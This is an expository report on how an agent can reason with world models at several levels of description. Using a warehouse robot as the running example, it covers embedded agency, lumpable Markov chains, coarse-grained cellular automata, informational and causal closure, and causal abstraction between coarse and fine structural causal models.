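# Multi-level world models: reasoning about one world at several levels of description

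## Why would an agent need more than one model of the same world?

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including what would happen if it acted differently. Examples include the street map a traveller uses to find the station and the equations an engineer uses to size a beam. Agents rarely use only one model. A doctor may think of a patient as a man who sleeps badly and has changed jobs, and a minute later as a blood pressure and a dose. Both are models of the same man. Multi-level world modelling is the problem of using such models together, which requires knowing when to use each one and how what is true in one affects the others.

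A world model need not be a separate part that somebody built in. Richens (2025) describes a long debate over whether human-level AI needs world models, given how hard they are to learn. Part of the answer is a mathematical proof that if an idealised agent can reach a wide enough range of distant goals, an outsider can construct an approximate model of its surroundings from the agent alone. The original proof covered agents that never randomise, in finite worlds they fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly observed worlds and to agents that randomise, though the model extracted from a randomising agent is less accurate.

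### The basic terms

An invented example will serve throughout. A warehouse robot fetches goods, and it has three models to work with:

- a route map, with sixty junctions and a travel time for each aisle between them;
- a simulator of its wheels and load, which tracks position, speed, grip and balance in steps of a hundredth of a second;
- a description of its own program, which lists the routines it runs and how long each one takes.

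All three describe the same robot in the same building.

A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system. The route map and the simulator are at different levels. The route map keeps fewer distinctions, so it is the coarse model and the simulator is the fine one. A function called a coarse-graining map links the two models by assigning a coarse state to each fine state. A coarse model together with its coarse-graining map is called an abstraction.

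The idea predates the current terminology. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) considers a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten. That world has 2¹², or 4,096, possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen can use a smaller world with two states. "The brown egg is rotten" describes the smaller world completely, but it corresponds to 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the larger one. Savage notes that the smaller world ignores distinctions between states but doesn't leave any states out.

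Levels do not have to be ordered from coarse to fine. The description of the robot's program is neither a coarser version of the simulator nor a finer one. A commenter on a web copy of *Embedded World-Models* gives a social example in which one model sorts people into families, another into organisations, and a third into ideologies, and none is built out of the others.

The robot has no sensor for how slippery the floor is, but the simulator contains a number for it, and the robot adjusts that number until the simulated wheel slip matches the slip it measures. Slipperiness is a latent variable here: a quantity included in the model to explain observations but never observed directly.

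### Why the complete picture does not fit

The obvious reason to use a coarse model is that it takes less computation. *Reductionism*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of engineers who model the flight of a Boeing 747 without representing individual quarks. A model that tracked the quarks would not have fitted in all the computer memory in the world in 2008, and would have taken longer than a human lifetime to run. Yudkowsky adds that such a model, if anyone could run it, would predict the flight better than the aerodynamic one does. On this view, an agent needs coarse models only because its memory and computing time are limited.

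If computing power were the only constraint, a big enough computer could perhaps do without coarse models. An embedded agent could not, because it is a physical part of the world it reasons about and is smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses two characters to contrast embedded agents with agents that stand outside their world. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his mind the whole game and every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Much of the theory of rational agents concerns agents like Alexei. Its leading example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every environment that a computer program could generate. No program could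 implement AIXI itself, so the theory defines rationality using an agent much bigger than any environment it has to consider.

Emmy can't model her world in every detail because she is part of it, and, as the survey puts it, "an agent can't fit inside its own head." The model would have to include every detail of her, and that part alone would be as big as she is, leaving no room for the rest of the world.

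Counting states also shows that an agent cannot avoid coarse-graining. Suppose its memory consists of *n* binary cells and the rest of the world of *m* more. The whole then has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possible states and the memory only 2ⁿ, so each state of the memory is compatible with 2ᵐ different states of the world. Whatever the agent stores therefore represents a set of possible worlds.

More memory does not remove the limit. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this by treating the agent as a small machine that runs inside a larger computation. They illustrate the idea with Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in this world is a finite patch of the grid. Lewandowski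 and colleagues prove that the size of the agent's internal state space bounds its capacity, so there are always patterns of input and output it cannot produce. A larger patch has a higher bound, but the grid around it can still do more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program learns by trial and error in an environment of fixed size, and designers can scale the agent up until it exceeds the environment.

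How strict is all this? Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* doubted that an embedded agent could never hold an exact model, and Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow for an exception. A world with simple laws and a simple beginning has a short description, which a small agent could store. That agent would possess the right model and still be unable to work out most of what follows from it. Counting arguments show that no agent can keep a separate record for every state its world might be in; they do not show that it must lack a compact recipe for the actual one. But a recipe is of little use to a robot that has to turn left in two seconds. Time runs out as well as memory, and either shortage is enough to force coarse models on the agent. (The exact limits on self-description are a matter for the section on how an agent should model its own computer.)

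### Switching, translating and arbitrating

Demski and Garrabrant briefly describe the multi-level problem and offer no solution. They picture an agent with several Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them) that describe the same world with different degrees of accuracy. Limited processing power forces the agent to use the less accurate networks most of the time, so it must decide when to switch to a more accurate one. It must also translate between the networks, because they do not correspond exactly, and arbitrate when they contradict one another. A contradiction may be harmless, since the high-level networks are understood to be approximations, or it may mean that a network at one level or the other needs revising.

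The robot has to decide when to switch from its route map to its simulator. On an ordinary run it plans with the route map alone, which takes a few milliseconds. Suppose a dispatcher sends it to move a tall rack of paint to bay 9. The route map gives 40 seconds by the ramp, which has a sharp curve, and 55 by the long aisle, but it doesn't account for the load. The robot could first simulate the curve. According to its description of its own program, this would take 8 seconds, during which it would have to stand still. If the ramp proves safe, the trip takes 48 seconds including the check, which is still faster than the long aisle. If not, the robot has to use the long aisle, and the total is 63 seconds instead of 55. The check would be a waste of time for a box of gloves, but it may be worthwhile for the paint, depending on how likely the rack is to tip and how bad that would be. The robot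 has to weigh these risks before it has the simulator's result.

To run the simulator, the robot must translate its place on the route map into exact starting values. The route map puts it at junction 12, facing the ramp, which fits an enormous number of starting states: any position inside the painted square, any speed up to a brisk walk, the rack dead centre or a little to the left. The coarse-graining map takes all of these to junction 12, so it can't be reversed to recover a single state, and the robot must pick one or try a spread of them. Translating from the simulator back to the route map can also be difficult. A simulated run might end with the robot stopped across the painted line, half in the junction and half on the ramp, and the route map has no such place. The simulator also has no variable for "blocked", which is a label on the route map. It represents a forklift parked across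 half an aisle only as surfaces at certain coordinates.

When two models disagree, the agent has to work out whether one of them is wrong. If the route map gives 40 seconds for the ramp and the simulator gives 46, neither is wrong, because the route map's times are averages over all loads and this load is heavy. But if the rack tips over at the curve in the simulator, while the route map marks the ramp as passable, one of the models needs correcting. The route map may need a weight limit, or the simulator's figure for slipperiness may date from a wet morning, before the floor dried. If the robot took three such racks up the ramp yesterday without trouble, the simulator is more likely to be wrong.

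A finer model is not automatically better. Yudkowsky's claim that a quark model would outperform an aerodynamic one assumes that the quark model is complete and correct, and nobody has such a model of a warehouse. The fine models people do have include their own assumptions. A comment on *Embedded World-Models* quotes a RAND Corporation report on military simulation, which warns that complex lower-level components usually serve particular purposes and rest on assumptions that depend on context, "some of which are tacit".

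Not every serious contradiction between models needs immediate repair. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that quantum theory and relativity are inconsistent where they overlap, and that physicists accept this because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Neither theory is a coarse version of the other, but an agent with models at several levels must likewise judge how much inconsistency to accept for the sake of accuracy. Goals add a further complication because an order like "deliver the rack" is stated in the route map's terms. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the survey's chapter on these problems, leaves open what happens to such goals when the high-level model changes.

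### Why Bayesian reasoning does not cover the three tasks

There is a standard way to handle several models at once. The agent gives each model a prior probability, raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted the data, and then averages the models' predictions. For data *y* and a quantity of interest Δ, the average over models *M*₁ to *M*ₖ is

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y).$$

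The weights *p*(*M*ₖ | *y*) add up to one, so when one model's weight rises, the total weight of the others falls. This suits rival hypotheses, of which at most one is true. If none is true, the averaging turns into selection as data accumulate, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. All the weight goes to the model closest to the true process, meaning the one whose predictive score falls least short of that process's score. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats the lack of a true model as the normal condition of science, where every available model is provisional, and warns that a high posterior probability does not show that the favoured model is true or even adequate.

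After enough trips, the robot would put nearly all its trust in either the route map or the simulator for every question, but it needs the route map to plan the afternoon and the simulator to get round the curve. The mistake is to treat the two models as competing hypotheses. "The robot is at junction 12" and "the left wheel is 3.21 metres from the wall" can both be true, and the second may be part of what makes the first true. Applying Bayes' rule is also a technical problem, because the rule requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to whatever the agent observes, and the route map assigns none to a reading of wheel slip.

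A Bayesian could reply that the agent should put everything into one large model, in which the coarse states are functions of the fine ones, so that no rival models remain. Yao and colleagues say that in principle they would prefer something similar, a larger model that includes the separate ones as special cases, though building it can take a lot of thought and computation. This is often sound advice in statistics, but it doesn't help an embedded agent, because the combined model is at least as large as the fine model, which was already too large for the agent to compute.

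The other assumption is that the reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Savage says in a footnote that his rational person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". The result of the simulation follows from the simulator's equations and the starting values, so a reasoner of Savage's kind would already know it and would gain nothing by spending 8 seconds on it. The problem of switching between models therefore does not arise in the standard theory. Treating each finished computation as new evidence is not a simple fix. Demski and Garrabrant report that a prior over mathematical statements that updates on each new proof tends to swing back and forth instead of settling.

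Binmore recalls that Savage confined his decision theory to "small worlds", in which a person can examine the implications of every possible piece of news in advance, and that he called its use elsewhere "preposterous".

Demski and Garrabrant note that Bayesian averaging still carries a guarantee in larger worlds, even when every model is false. If the robot gives some model a prior probability of 1/8, then over any number of observations, the average's total logarithmic score falls short of that model's by at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits. This guarantee covers only predictions, so estimates of latent variables may still be badly off. To compute the average, the robot also has to run every model at every step, including the simulator, which is the computation it was trying to avoid. Bayes' rule is still the right tool for narrower jobs, such as estimating from wheel slip whether the floor is wet.

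Whether to look for a replacement at the same level of generality is disputed. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* argues that theories of ideal belief get their content from a judge who stands above all the strategies an agent could carry out, so they cannot explain why one practical strategy beats another. Another replies that in chess, searching every line of play to the end is ideal but infeasible, yet that ideal led to a method that works well, which is to search a few moves deep and then apply a rough score to the position. The chess example gives the reply some support. It also contains a small instance of the multi-level problem, since the program uses exact rules for a few moves and a coarse evaluation after that, and its designer had to decide where to switch.

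This report covers translating first, because the other two tasks make little sense until it is clear what a coarse state stands for. That part explains when a coarse description has laws of its own, when it agrees with a fine one about causes, how to test the match, and what to do when the concepts differ. The report then discusses what an acting agent must keep, what detail is worth, which coarse results hold for the fine model, and how machines learn levels. After that it covers arbitration and the awkward case of an agent modelling its own computer. It ends by discussing whether high-level patterns are real, what we can learn about AI systems from David Marr's three levels of explanation, and how much of the subject is settled.

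## When does a coarse description follow laws of its own?

A coarse model has closure when its present state predicts its next state as well as the fine state would. The robot's route map, for example, marks every aisle as clear or blocked. Suppose the robot has to predict whether an aisle that is blocked now will be clear in a minute. The map is enough if the odds are the same whatever is in the way. But if pallets tend to stay and forklifts tend to leave, the prediction also depends on what is blocking the aisle, which the map leaves out. If a coarse model is closed, the robot can run it for any number of steps without consulting the fine one, and its coarse predictions will be no less accurate.

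### Merging states

The simplest setting for closure is a Markov chain, a system that moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For example, an aisle checked once a minute may be clear (state *a*), blocked by a pallet (state *b*), or blocked by a forklift (state *c*). The route map merges *b* and *c* into "blocked".

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when such a merger is safe. Sort the states into blocks. The chain is lumpable if all the states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each other block. In symbols, for any two states *x* and *x*′ in the same block, and for every block *B*,

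$$\sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid x').$$

For the aisle, this comes down to one equation: *p*(*a* | *b*) = *p*(*a* | *c*). If pallets and forklifts both clear within a minute with probability 0.2, the merged chain has an exact law of its own, in which "blocked" becomes "clear" with probability 0.2. It makes no difference how often a forklift takes the place of a pallet, because those moves stay inside the block. (Bisimulation extends the condition to actions and rewards, and comes up in the section on what an acting agent must keep.)

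Now suppose that forklifts clear with probability 0.6 each minute and pallets still clear with probability 0.2, that new blockages are equally likely to be either, and that neither turns into the other. An aisle that has just become blocked will clear in the next minute with probability 0.4, the average of the two. If it is still blocked after that minute, the obstacle is more likely to be a pallet, and the probability drops to 0.33. A minute later it is 0.28, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. Knowing only that the aisle is blocked no longer determines the probability that it will clear, so the robot can improve its forecast by counting how long the aisle has been blocked.

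Counting helps but does not restore closure. After two minutes, the best forecast from the coarse record is 0.28, while someone who could see the obstacle would forecast either 0.2 or 0.6.

When closure holds, the coarse description can have far fewer states than the full one. The Ehrenfest model, a simplified textbook model of a gas, has *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and changes chambers with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*, regardless of which molecules they are. With 40 molecules, the count has 41 possible values, while the full description has 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to illustrate that a simulation of the count alone is exact. It also notes that lumpable chains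 are the exception, and that after most ways of merging states, the next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

### Memory and noise

The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, from physics, gives a general account of what happens when a coarse description is not closed. It rewrites the equations for a system with many variables as equations for the few we want to keep. *Data-driven dynamical coarse-graining for condensed matter systems* (2023) explains that the new equations have three components: one that depends on the present values of the kept variables, a memory term that depends on their past values, and a noise term.

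The blocked aisle example has a rough counterpart to each term. Over a long run, blocked aisles clear at an average rate of 0.3 a minute, which is the best estimate a model could make knowing only that an aisle is blocked. The memory term corresponds to the correction for how long the aisle has been blocked. Any effect of the pallet or forklift that remains after that correction looks like noise at the level of the map.

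Memory arises because the variables a model keeps can affect the ones it omits, which later affect the kept variables in turn. For example, hard driving heats the robot's motors, and hot motors slow it down for the next ten minutes. A model with no variable for temperature can predict the speed only by using data from recent trips. The motors' temperature at the start of the record is also unknown, so the model treats its effect on speed as noise.

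Rewriting the equations this way doesn't by itself make the problem easier. The new equations are exact, but their noise term still depends on all the variables that were supposed to be eliminated. *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2018) points out that the coarse equation stays unclosed until the noise is replaced with a simpler random process that has similar statistics. The memory term is also hard to compute. *A Systematic Analysis of the Memory term in Coarse-Grained models* (Di Pasquale, Hudson and colleagues, 2020) notes that a physical law, the fluctuation-dissipation relation, links memory and noise, and that both are harder to estimate than the part that depends on the present state.

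Both terms become manageable when the omitted variables change much faster than the kept ones. Vibration in the robot's wheels dies away in a fraction of a second, while a step on the route map takes tens of seconds, so the vibration at one step doesn't depend on the vibration at the step before. It adds only an average effect, which the map's travel times can include, and a small random error that is independent at each step. A model that uses only the present state then does nearly as well as one that uses the full history. Di Pasquale and colleagues develop this kind of memoryless approximation. A change in motor temperature, however, lasts for several trips, so the robot would have to keep a record of recent trips or add temperature to the map.

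A Markov chain behaves the same way if it moves within a block far more often than it leaves. If pallets and forklifts replaced each other every few seconds, the aisle would have about the same chance of clearing each minute, however long it had been blocked.

### Predictable versions of unpredictable systems

Separated timescales give approximate closure. It is harder to determine how often an exact coarse law exists. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to answer that question for a family of systems small enough to search. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

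An elementary cellular automaton is a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life. It is a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Some produce patterns that look random. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most of the complex-looking ones are computationally irreducible, which means that finding out what the row looks like after a million steps takes as much work as running all million steps. He suggested that systems like this are the reason scientists find complex phenomena so hard to model.

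Israeli and Goldenfeld cut the row into blocks of *N* cells. For every possible run of three neighbouring blocks, they computed what the middle block would look like *N* steps later. They then sorted the block patterns into fewer coarse colours and checked whether any two runs with the same coarse colours always produced the same coarse colour in the middle. This requirement is the lumpability condition without the probabilities. A sorting that meets it yields a coarse automaton with its own rule. One step of this automaton exactly matches *N* steps of the original, from any starting row.

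Checking every sorting is difficult because there are so many. With blocks of four cells, there are already 65,534 ways to sort the patterns into two colours, leaving out the two that give every pattern the same colour. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all the two-colour sortings up to that size. In a second search, they merged two patterns and then whatever others the check required, until the check passed or all the patterns had been merged into one.

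They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped forms. In 2006 they did not know whether these rules have no coarse version or whether they had too little computing power to find one, though they suspected the latter.

Rule 184, a toy model of traffic, has a good coarse version. Black cells are cars, and a car moves right if the next cell is empty. When cells are grouped in blocks of two, the coarse colours stand for no cars, one car and two cars. The coarse rule then describes empty road, flowing traffic and jams without tracking individual cars.

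Rule 146 is more surprising because its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and coloured a coarse cell black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges until they vanish. Changing a detail of the starting row that the coarse version drops can set off differences that spread without limit at the fine level, yet the coarse picture stays exactly the same. A coarse law can therefore be reliable even when small errors in the starting row make fine-level predictions fail.

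Still, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, the only elementary rule with such a proof was rule 110, which can carry out any computation. They found a coarse version of rule 110 that is perfectly predictable but dull. Rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so this pattern can appear only in the starting row. If a coarse cell is black when its block has that pattern and white otherwise, the whole coarse row is white after one step and stays white.

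Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example outside the elementary rules, a 14-colour automaton by Albert and Culik that can also imitate any other. One coarse version of it has four colours and a rule by which every cell keeps its colour, and this version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure. However, Albert and Culik's construction leaves part of the rule table blank, and the example depends on Israeli and Goldenfeld's choice to have cells keep their colour in those cases.

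These cases show that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects. Irreducibility concerns the full detail, and a coarse question about the same system may have a quick answer. But the cases give much less reason to expect a quick answer to the particular question somebody cares about. The figure of 240 counts every valid merger, however slight, and one coarse version of rule 110 merges only two of 64 block patterns. The system determines which coarse descriptions are closed, and an observer can only choose among those.

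Closed descriptions seem to be much more common than chance would predict. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a two-colour coarse version, compared with about one in 16 million four-colour automata picked at random. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to how a block rule is made. It comes from running a very short rule repeatedly, so it has far more structure than a random table. They conjecture that nearly every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, and support this with numerical experiments, not a proof.

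### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues compare closed levels to software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the state of any particular electron. The researchers distinguish three ways a coarse process *Z* can be self-contained relative to the fine process *X* it summarises.

Informational closure concerns prediction. It requires that the past of *X* carry no more information about the future of *Z* than the past of *Z* does:

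$$I(Z_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L}) = I(X_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L}) \quad \text{for every } L.$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and *L* is how far ahead the forecast reaches. The difference between the two sides measures, in bits, how far a coarse model falls short. The condition is slightly weaker than lumpability because the coarse model may use its whole past. For example, if a system cycles through four states and the coarse description labels the first two A and the last two B, the record is AABBAABB. The latest letter does not determine the next one, but the last two letters do, so the process is informationally closed without being lumpable.

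Causal closure is defined by comparing two ways of grouping histories. The first groups coarse histories that lead to the same forecast for the coarse future. These groups and the transitions between them form the ε-machine of *Z*. The second groups fine histories that lead to the same forecast for the coarse future, which gives the υ-machine. *Z* is causally closed if the two machines are equivalent, so that every fine distinction that affects the coarse future is visible at the coarse level.

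The fine process also has an ε-machine, built from its own histories and future. The coarse process *Z* is computationally closed if merging states of that machine gives the ε-machine of *Z*. Anyone who has the fine theory can then get the coarse one by simplifying it.

The aisle with slow pallets and fast forklifts fails all three tests. The fine level has three classes of history: clear, pallet and forklift. The coarse level has infinitely many, because each extra minute of blockage changes the forecast. The best theory of the coarse record therefore has more states than the best theory of the fine one, so merging the three fine states cannot produce it. Rosas and colleagues give a similar chain as a counterexample.

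They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure if the coarse state depends only on the present fine state. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as their counterexample shows. A chain has four states. From states 1 and 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The coarse description merges 1 and 2 into "heads" and 3 and 4 into "tails". If all four states are equally likely at the start, the coarse record is statistically identical to tosses of a fair coin. Its ε-machine has a single state, so computational closure holds trivially. But the current fine state determines the next toss, so the coarse model misses one bit of predictive information per toss. Someone who learned the model from coarse data alone could not discover that a better predictor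 exists, however much data they had.

The coin-toss law also depends on how the chain starts, because if it starts in state 1, the next toss is certain to be heads. Probabilists call a chain weakly lumpable if merging works for at least one starting distribution and strongly lumpable if it works for all of them. The Kemeny and Snell condition guarantees strong lumpability. Under some technical assumptions, Rosas and colleagues show that informationally closed levels correspond to strongly lumpable mergers of the fine ε-machine's states, so existing algorithms for finding lumpable mergers can also search for closed levels.

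A level can be informationally closed and still be uninteresting. A stream of pure noise inside a larger system is closed because nothing at any level helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing ε-machines. The ε-machine for pure noise has one state, like the one for a constant, so they class such a level as computing nothing.

### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

These definitions provide a test for closed levels but do not explain why such levels exist. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proposes symmetry as the explanation. Swapping two molecules in the Ehrenfest model leaves every transition probability unchanged. Merging all the states that such swaps turn into each other leaves only the number of molecules in each container. Rosas proves that merging states in this way produces a closed level in any Markov chain whose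 transition probabilities are unchanged by a group of permutations of its states. A smaller group within the larger one merges fewer states, so a single system can have a hierarchy of closed levels.

He tried this on simulated Hopfield networks, which store patterns and settle into one that resembles their starting state. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Coarse descriptions based on the symmetries, such as which letter is present regardless of orientation, predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random coarse descriptions of the same size did.

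An embedded agent whose measurements respect the same symmetries as the system can also update its beliefs about the coarse state from coarse measurements alone, without representing the fine state. The proofs require exact symmetry, so they apply to interchangeable molecules in a model gas but not to pallets of different weights.

The review *Emergence* (2025) restates the three closures and says it is unclear how they relate to novelty, another way of defining emergence. This objection is about what to call emergent, so an agent could accept it and still use closure to decide which coarse models it can run on their own. A more practical obstacle, which Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, is that ε-machines are hard to estimate from data for large systems.

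Despite its name, causal closure doesn't always support claims about interventions. Both machines in its definition come from conditional probabilities, and Rosas and colleagues say that these support such claims only if *X* captures the whole system. Suppose pallets usually disappear just before the lunch break because a worker collects them then. A model without the worker could forecast clear aisles very well from the time of day, but it couldn't be used to predict what happens if somebody changes the clock.

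## When do a coarse and a fine causal model agree?

As the warehouse clock illustrates, a model that forecasts well can still mislead someone who wants to change things. An agent chooses between actions, so it needs coarse models that correctly predict the effects of interventions, which set a variable from outside the system.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, a formalism due to Judea Pearl, contains two kinds of variable. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. In the warehouse, suppose the worker who collects the pallets before lunch goes by a phone, not by the clock. The true time *T* is then exogenous, and three equations give the clock reading *C*, whether the worker comes (*W*), and whether the aisle is clear (*A*):

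- *C* = *T*
- *W* = 1 if *T* is just before lunch, and 0 otherwise
- *A* = *W*

An intervention replaces the equations of some variables with constants and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting the clock to 11:55 replaces *C* = *T* with *C* = 11:55. Neither *W* nor *A* depends on *C*, so the aisle doesn't change. Given a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, the model determines a distribution over the other variables, and each intervention produces a new one.

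Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, link causal models to the human activities of seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Observational data generally do not determine the effects of interventions, because models that agree on every observation can disagree about those effects.

### Why total cholesterol is a bad variable

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, take an example from a 2004 paper by Spirtes and Scheines. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that changed it. Some experiments found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. In the simplified model, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. Rubenstein and colleagues report a medical consensus that LDL promotes heart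 disease and HDL protects against it.

Suppose a patient has 120 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, for a total cholesterol of 170. One diet adds 30 units of LDL, and another adds 30 units of HDL. Both bring the total to 200, but the first raises the risk of heart disease and the second lowers it. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect on the risk.

Total cholesterol might still predict heart disease well in a population where most of the variation comes from LDL, and more observations of that population would not reveal the problem. The argument holds whenever a unit of LDL has a different effect from a unit of HDL, even if HDL is not protective.

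### Two routes to one answer

Rubenstein and colleagues turn this into a general test. It uses a coarse-graining map τ from fine states to coarse states, and a second map ω from fine interventions to coarse ones. For a fine intervention *i*, there are two ways to get a coarse prediction:

1. Carry out *i* in the fine model, work out the distribution over fine states, and coarse-grain it with τ.
2. Translate *i* into the coarse intervention ω(*i*), and carry that out in the coarse model.

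The two models are consistent if both routes give the same distribution for every intervention the modeller allows:

$$\tau\big(P_{\text{fine}}^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,do(\omega(i))}.$$

A coarse model that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol alone cannot agree with a fine model that uses LDL and HDL separately. An LDL of 150 with an HDL of 50 gives a total of 200, and so does an LDL of 120 with an HDL of 80. The fine model predicts different rates of heart disease for these two cases, but the coarse model must predict the same rate for both, whatever equation it uses.

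Other sums and averages do give a coarse model that agrees with the fine one. Suppose *n* heaters warm a hall with *m* thermometers, and each heater's effect on each thermometer is proportional to its power. If an extra watt from any heater adds the same amount *a* to the sum of the readings, the average reading is *an*/*m* times the average power, plus noise. The two models then agree about interventions that set all the heaters at once. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this, and also that, in models without feedback loops, a modeller can drop variables that nobody intervenes on. The warehouse model can therefore leave out the worker, as long as it makes the aisle depend on the true time and not on the clock.

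Rubenstein and colleagues call a match of this kind an exact transformation, and they require two further conditions. Every coarse intervention needs at least one fine version, and ω must preserve order. This means that if one fine intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their translations. To see why order matters, suppose *X*₁ is always 1 unless somebody changes it, and the coarse model keeps only the sum *X*₁ + *X*₂. Setting *X*₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, so a modeller might translate it as "set the sum to 1". Setting *X*₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second action adds to the first in the fine model, but in the coarse model it has to replace "set the sum to 1" with "set the sum to 0". Without the order condition, a translation could even turn doing nothing in the fine model into an intervention in the coarse one.

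If a transformation is exact, Rubenstein and colleagues argue, we can treat the coarse variables as causes in their own right. (Whether they can be causes when the fine variables already do all the work is a matter for the section on whether high-level patterns are real.)

### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that exact transformations can also hold between unrelated models. For example, if a model of a chess clock and a model of a thunderstorm allow no interventions, and each makes one setting of its exogenous variables certain, then each model has only one possible outcome. A map from the clock's states to the storm's is an exact transformation if it sends the clock's possible outcome to the storm's, wherever it sends the clock's other states. An exact transformation from the storm to the clock can be built the same way.

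Many of these maps pass only because of a convenient choice of probabilities. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which requires that for every distribution over the fine model's exogenous variables, some distribution for the coarse model makes the two match exactly. This rules out any map that leads to a state the storm model cannot produce, such as thunder without lightning, when the clock is allowed other settings. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the problem by using a different mathematical framework, where the consistency condition does not involve the choice of probabilities.

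Uniform transformations leave two loopholes. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, while the two are unconnected in another. The only interventions allowed in the first model set the switch, and the only ones allowed in the second set the switch and the lamp to the same value. The outcomes always match, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link. The problem is that ω translates "set the switch" into "set the switch and the lamp" even though τ leaves every state unchanged.

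The other loophole lets the coarse model have more detail than the fine one. A modeller can add a variable that is always 1 in practice and write arbitrary equations for what would happen if it were 0. Those equations are never tested, because nothing in the fine model corresponds to the variable being 0. A map that sends every state of the chess clock to a single outcome of the storm also qualifies for the same reason, since it leaves the storm's other states untested.

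Beckers and Halpern close both loopholes with a stricter relation, τ-abstraction. Under this relation, τ determines ω, so the modeller no longer chooses it, and every coarse state must be the coarse-graining of some fine state.

### Interventions with no counterpart

We can derive ω from τ. Given a fine intervention, we apply τ to every fine state consistent with it. If the resulting coarse states are exactly those in which certain coarse variables have fixed values and the rest are free, then ω maps the fine intervention to the coarse intervention that sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, the fine intervention has no coarse counterpart.

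Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, who may see either of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, the number of yes votes in each group, and the winner. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total in the coarse model. Setting only voter 3's vote to yes has no counterpart there, because it limits the group's total to between 1 and 33, which neither fixes the total nor leaves it free.

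The definition handles such cases by giving each model a list of allowed interventions and requiring the models to agree only on those. This keeps the claim of agreement true, but the excluded interventions can still happen. If somebody bribes voter 3, the coarse model can't predict the result, so an agent that cares about the result has to use the fine model.

A bad model can also pass if the list of allowed interventions is too short. If the list includes no interventions on LDL or HDL, a model with only total cholesterol and heart disease can qualify as a τ-abstraction, because it only has to match what happens when nobody intervenes. Under strong abstraction, the modeller no longer chooses the list. It includes every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart, and every possible coarse intervention must be the counterpart of at least one of them. The cholesterol model then fails,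 because setting total cholesterol to 200 must have a single effect on heart disease, but the effect depends on the mix of LDL and HDL.

This requirement also rules out some useful models. Suppose a fine model describes an object by its speed, height and mass, and a coarse one by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so under the rule it corresponds to no intervention on the coarse model, even though it changes both energies. The coarse model is therefore not a strong abstraction of the fine one, but it is still a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set speed, height and mass together.

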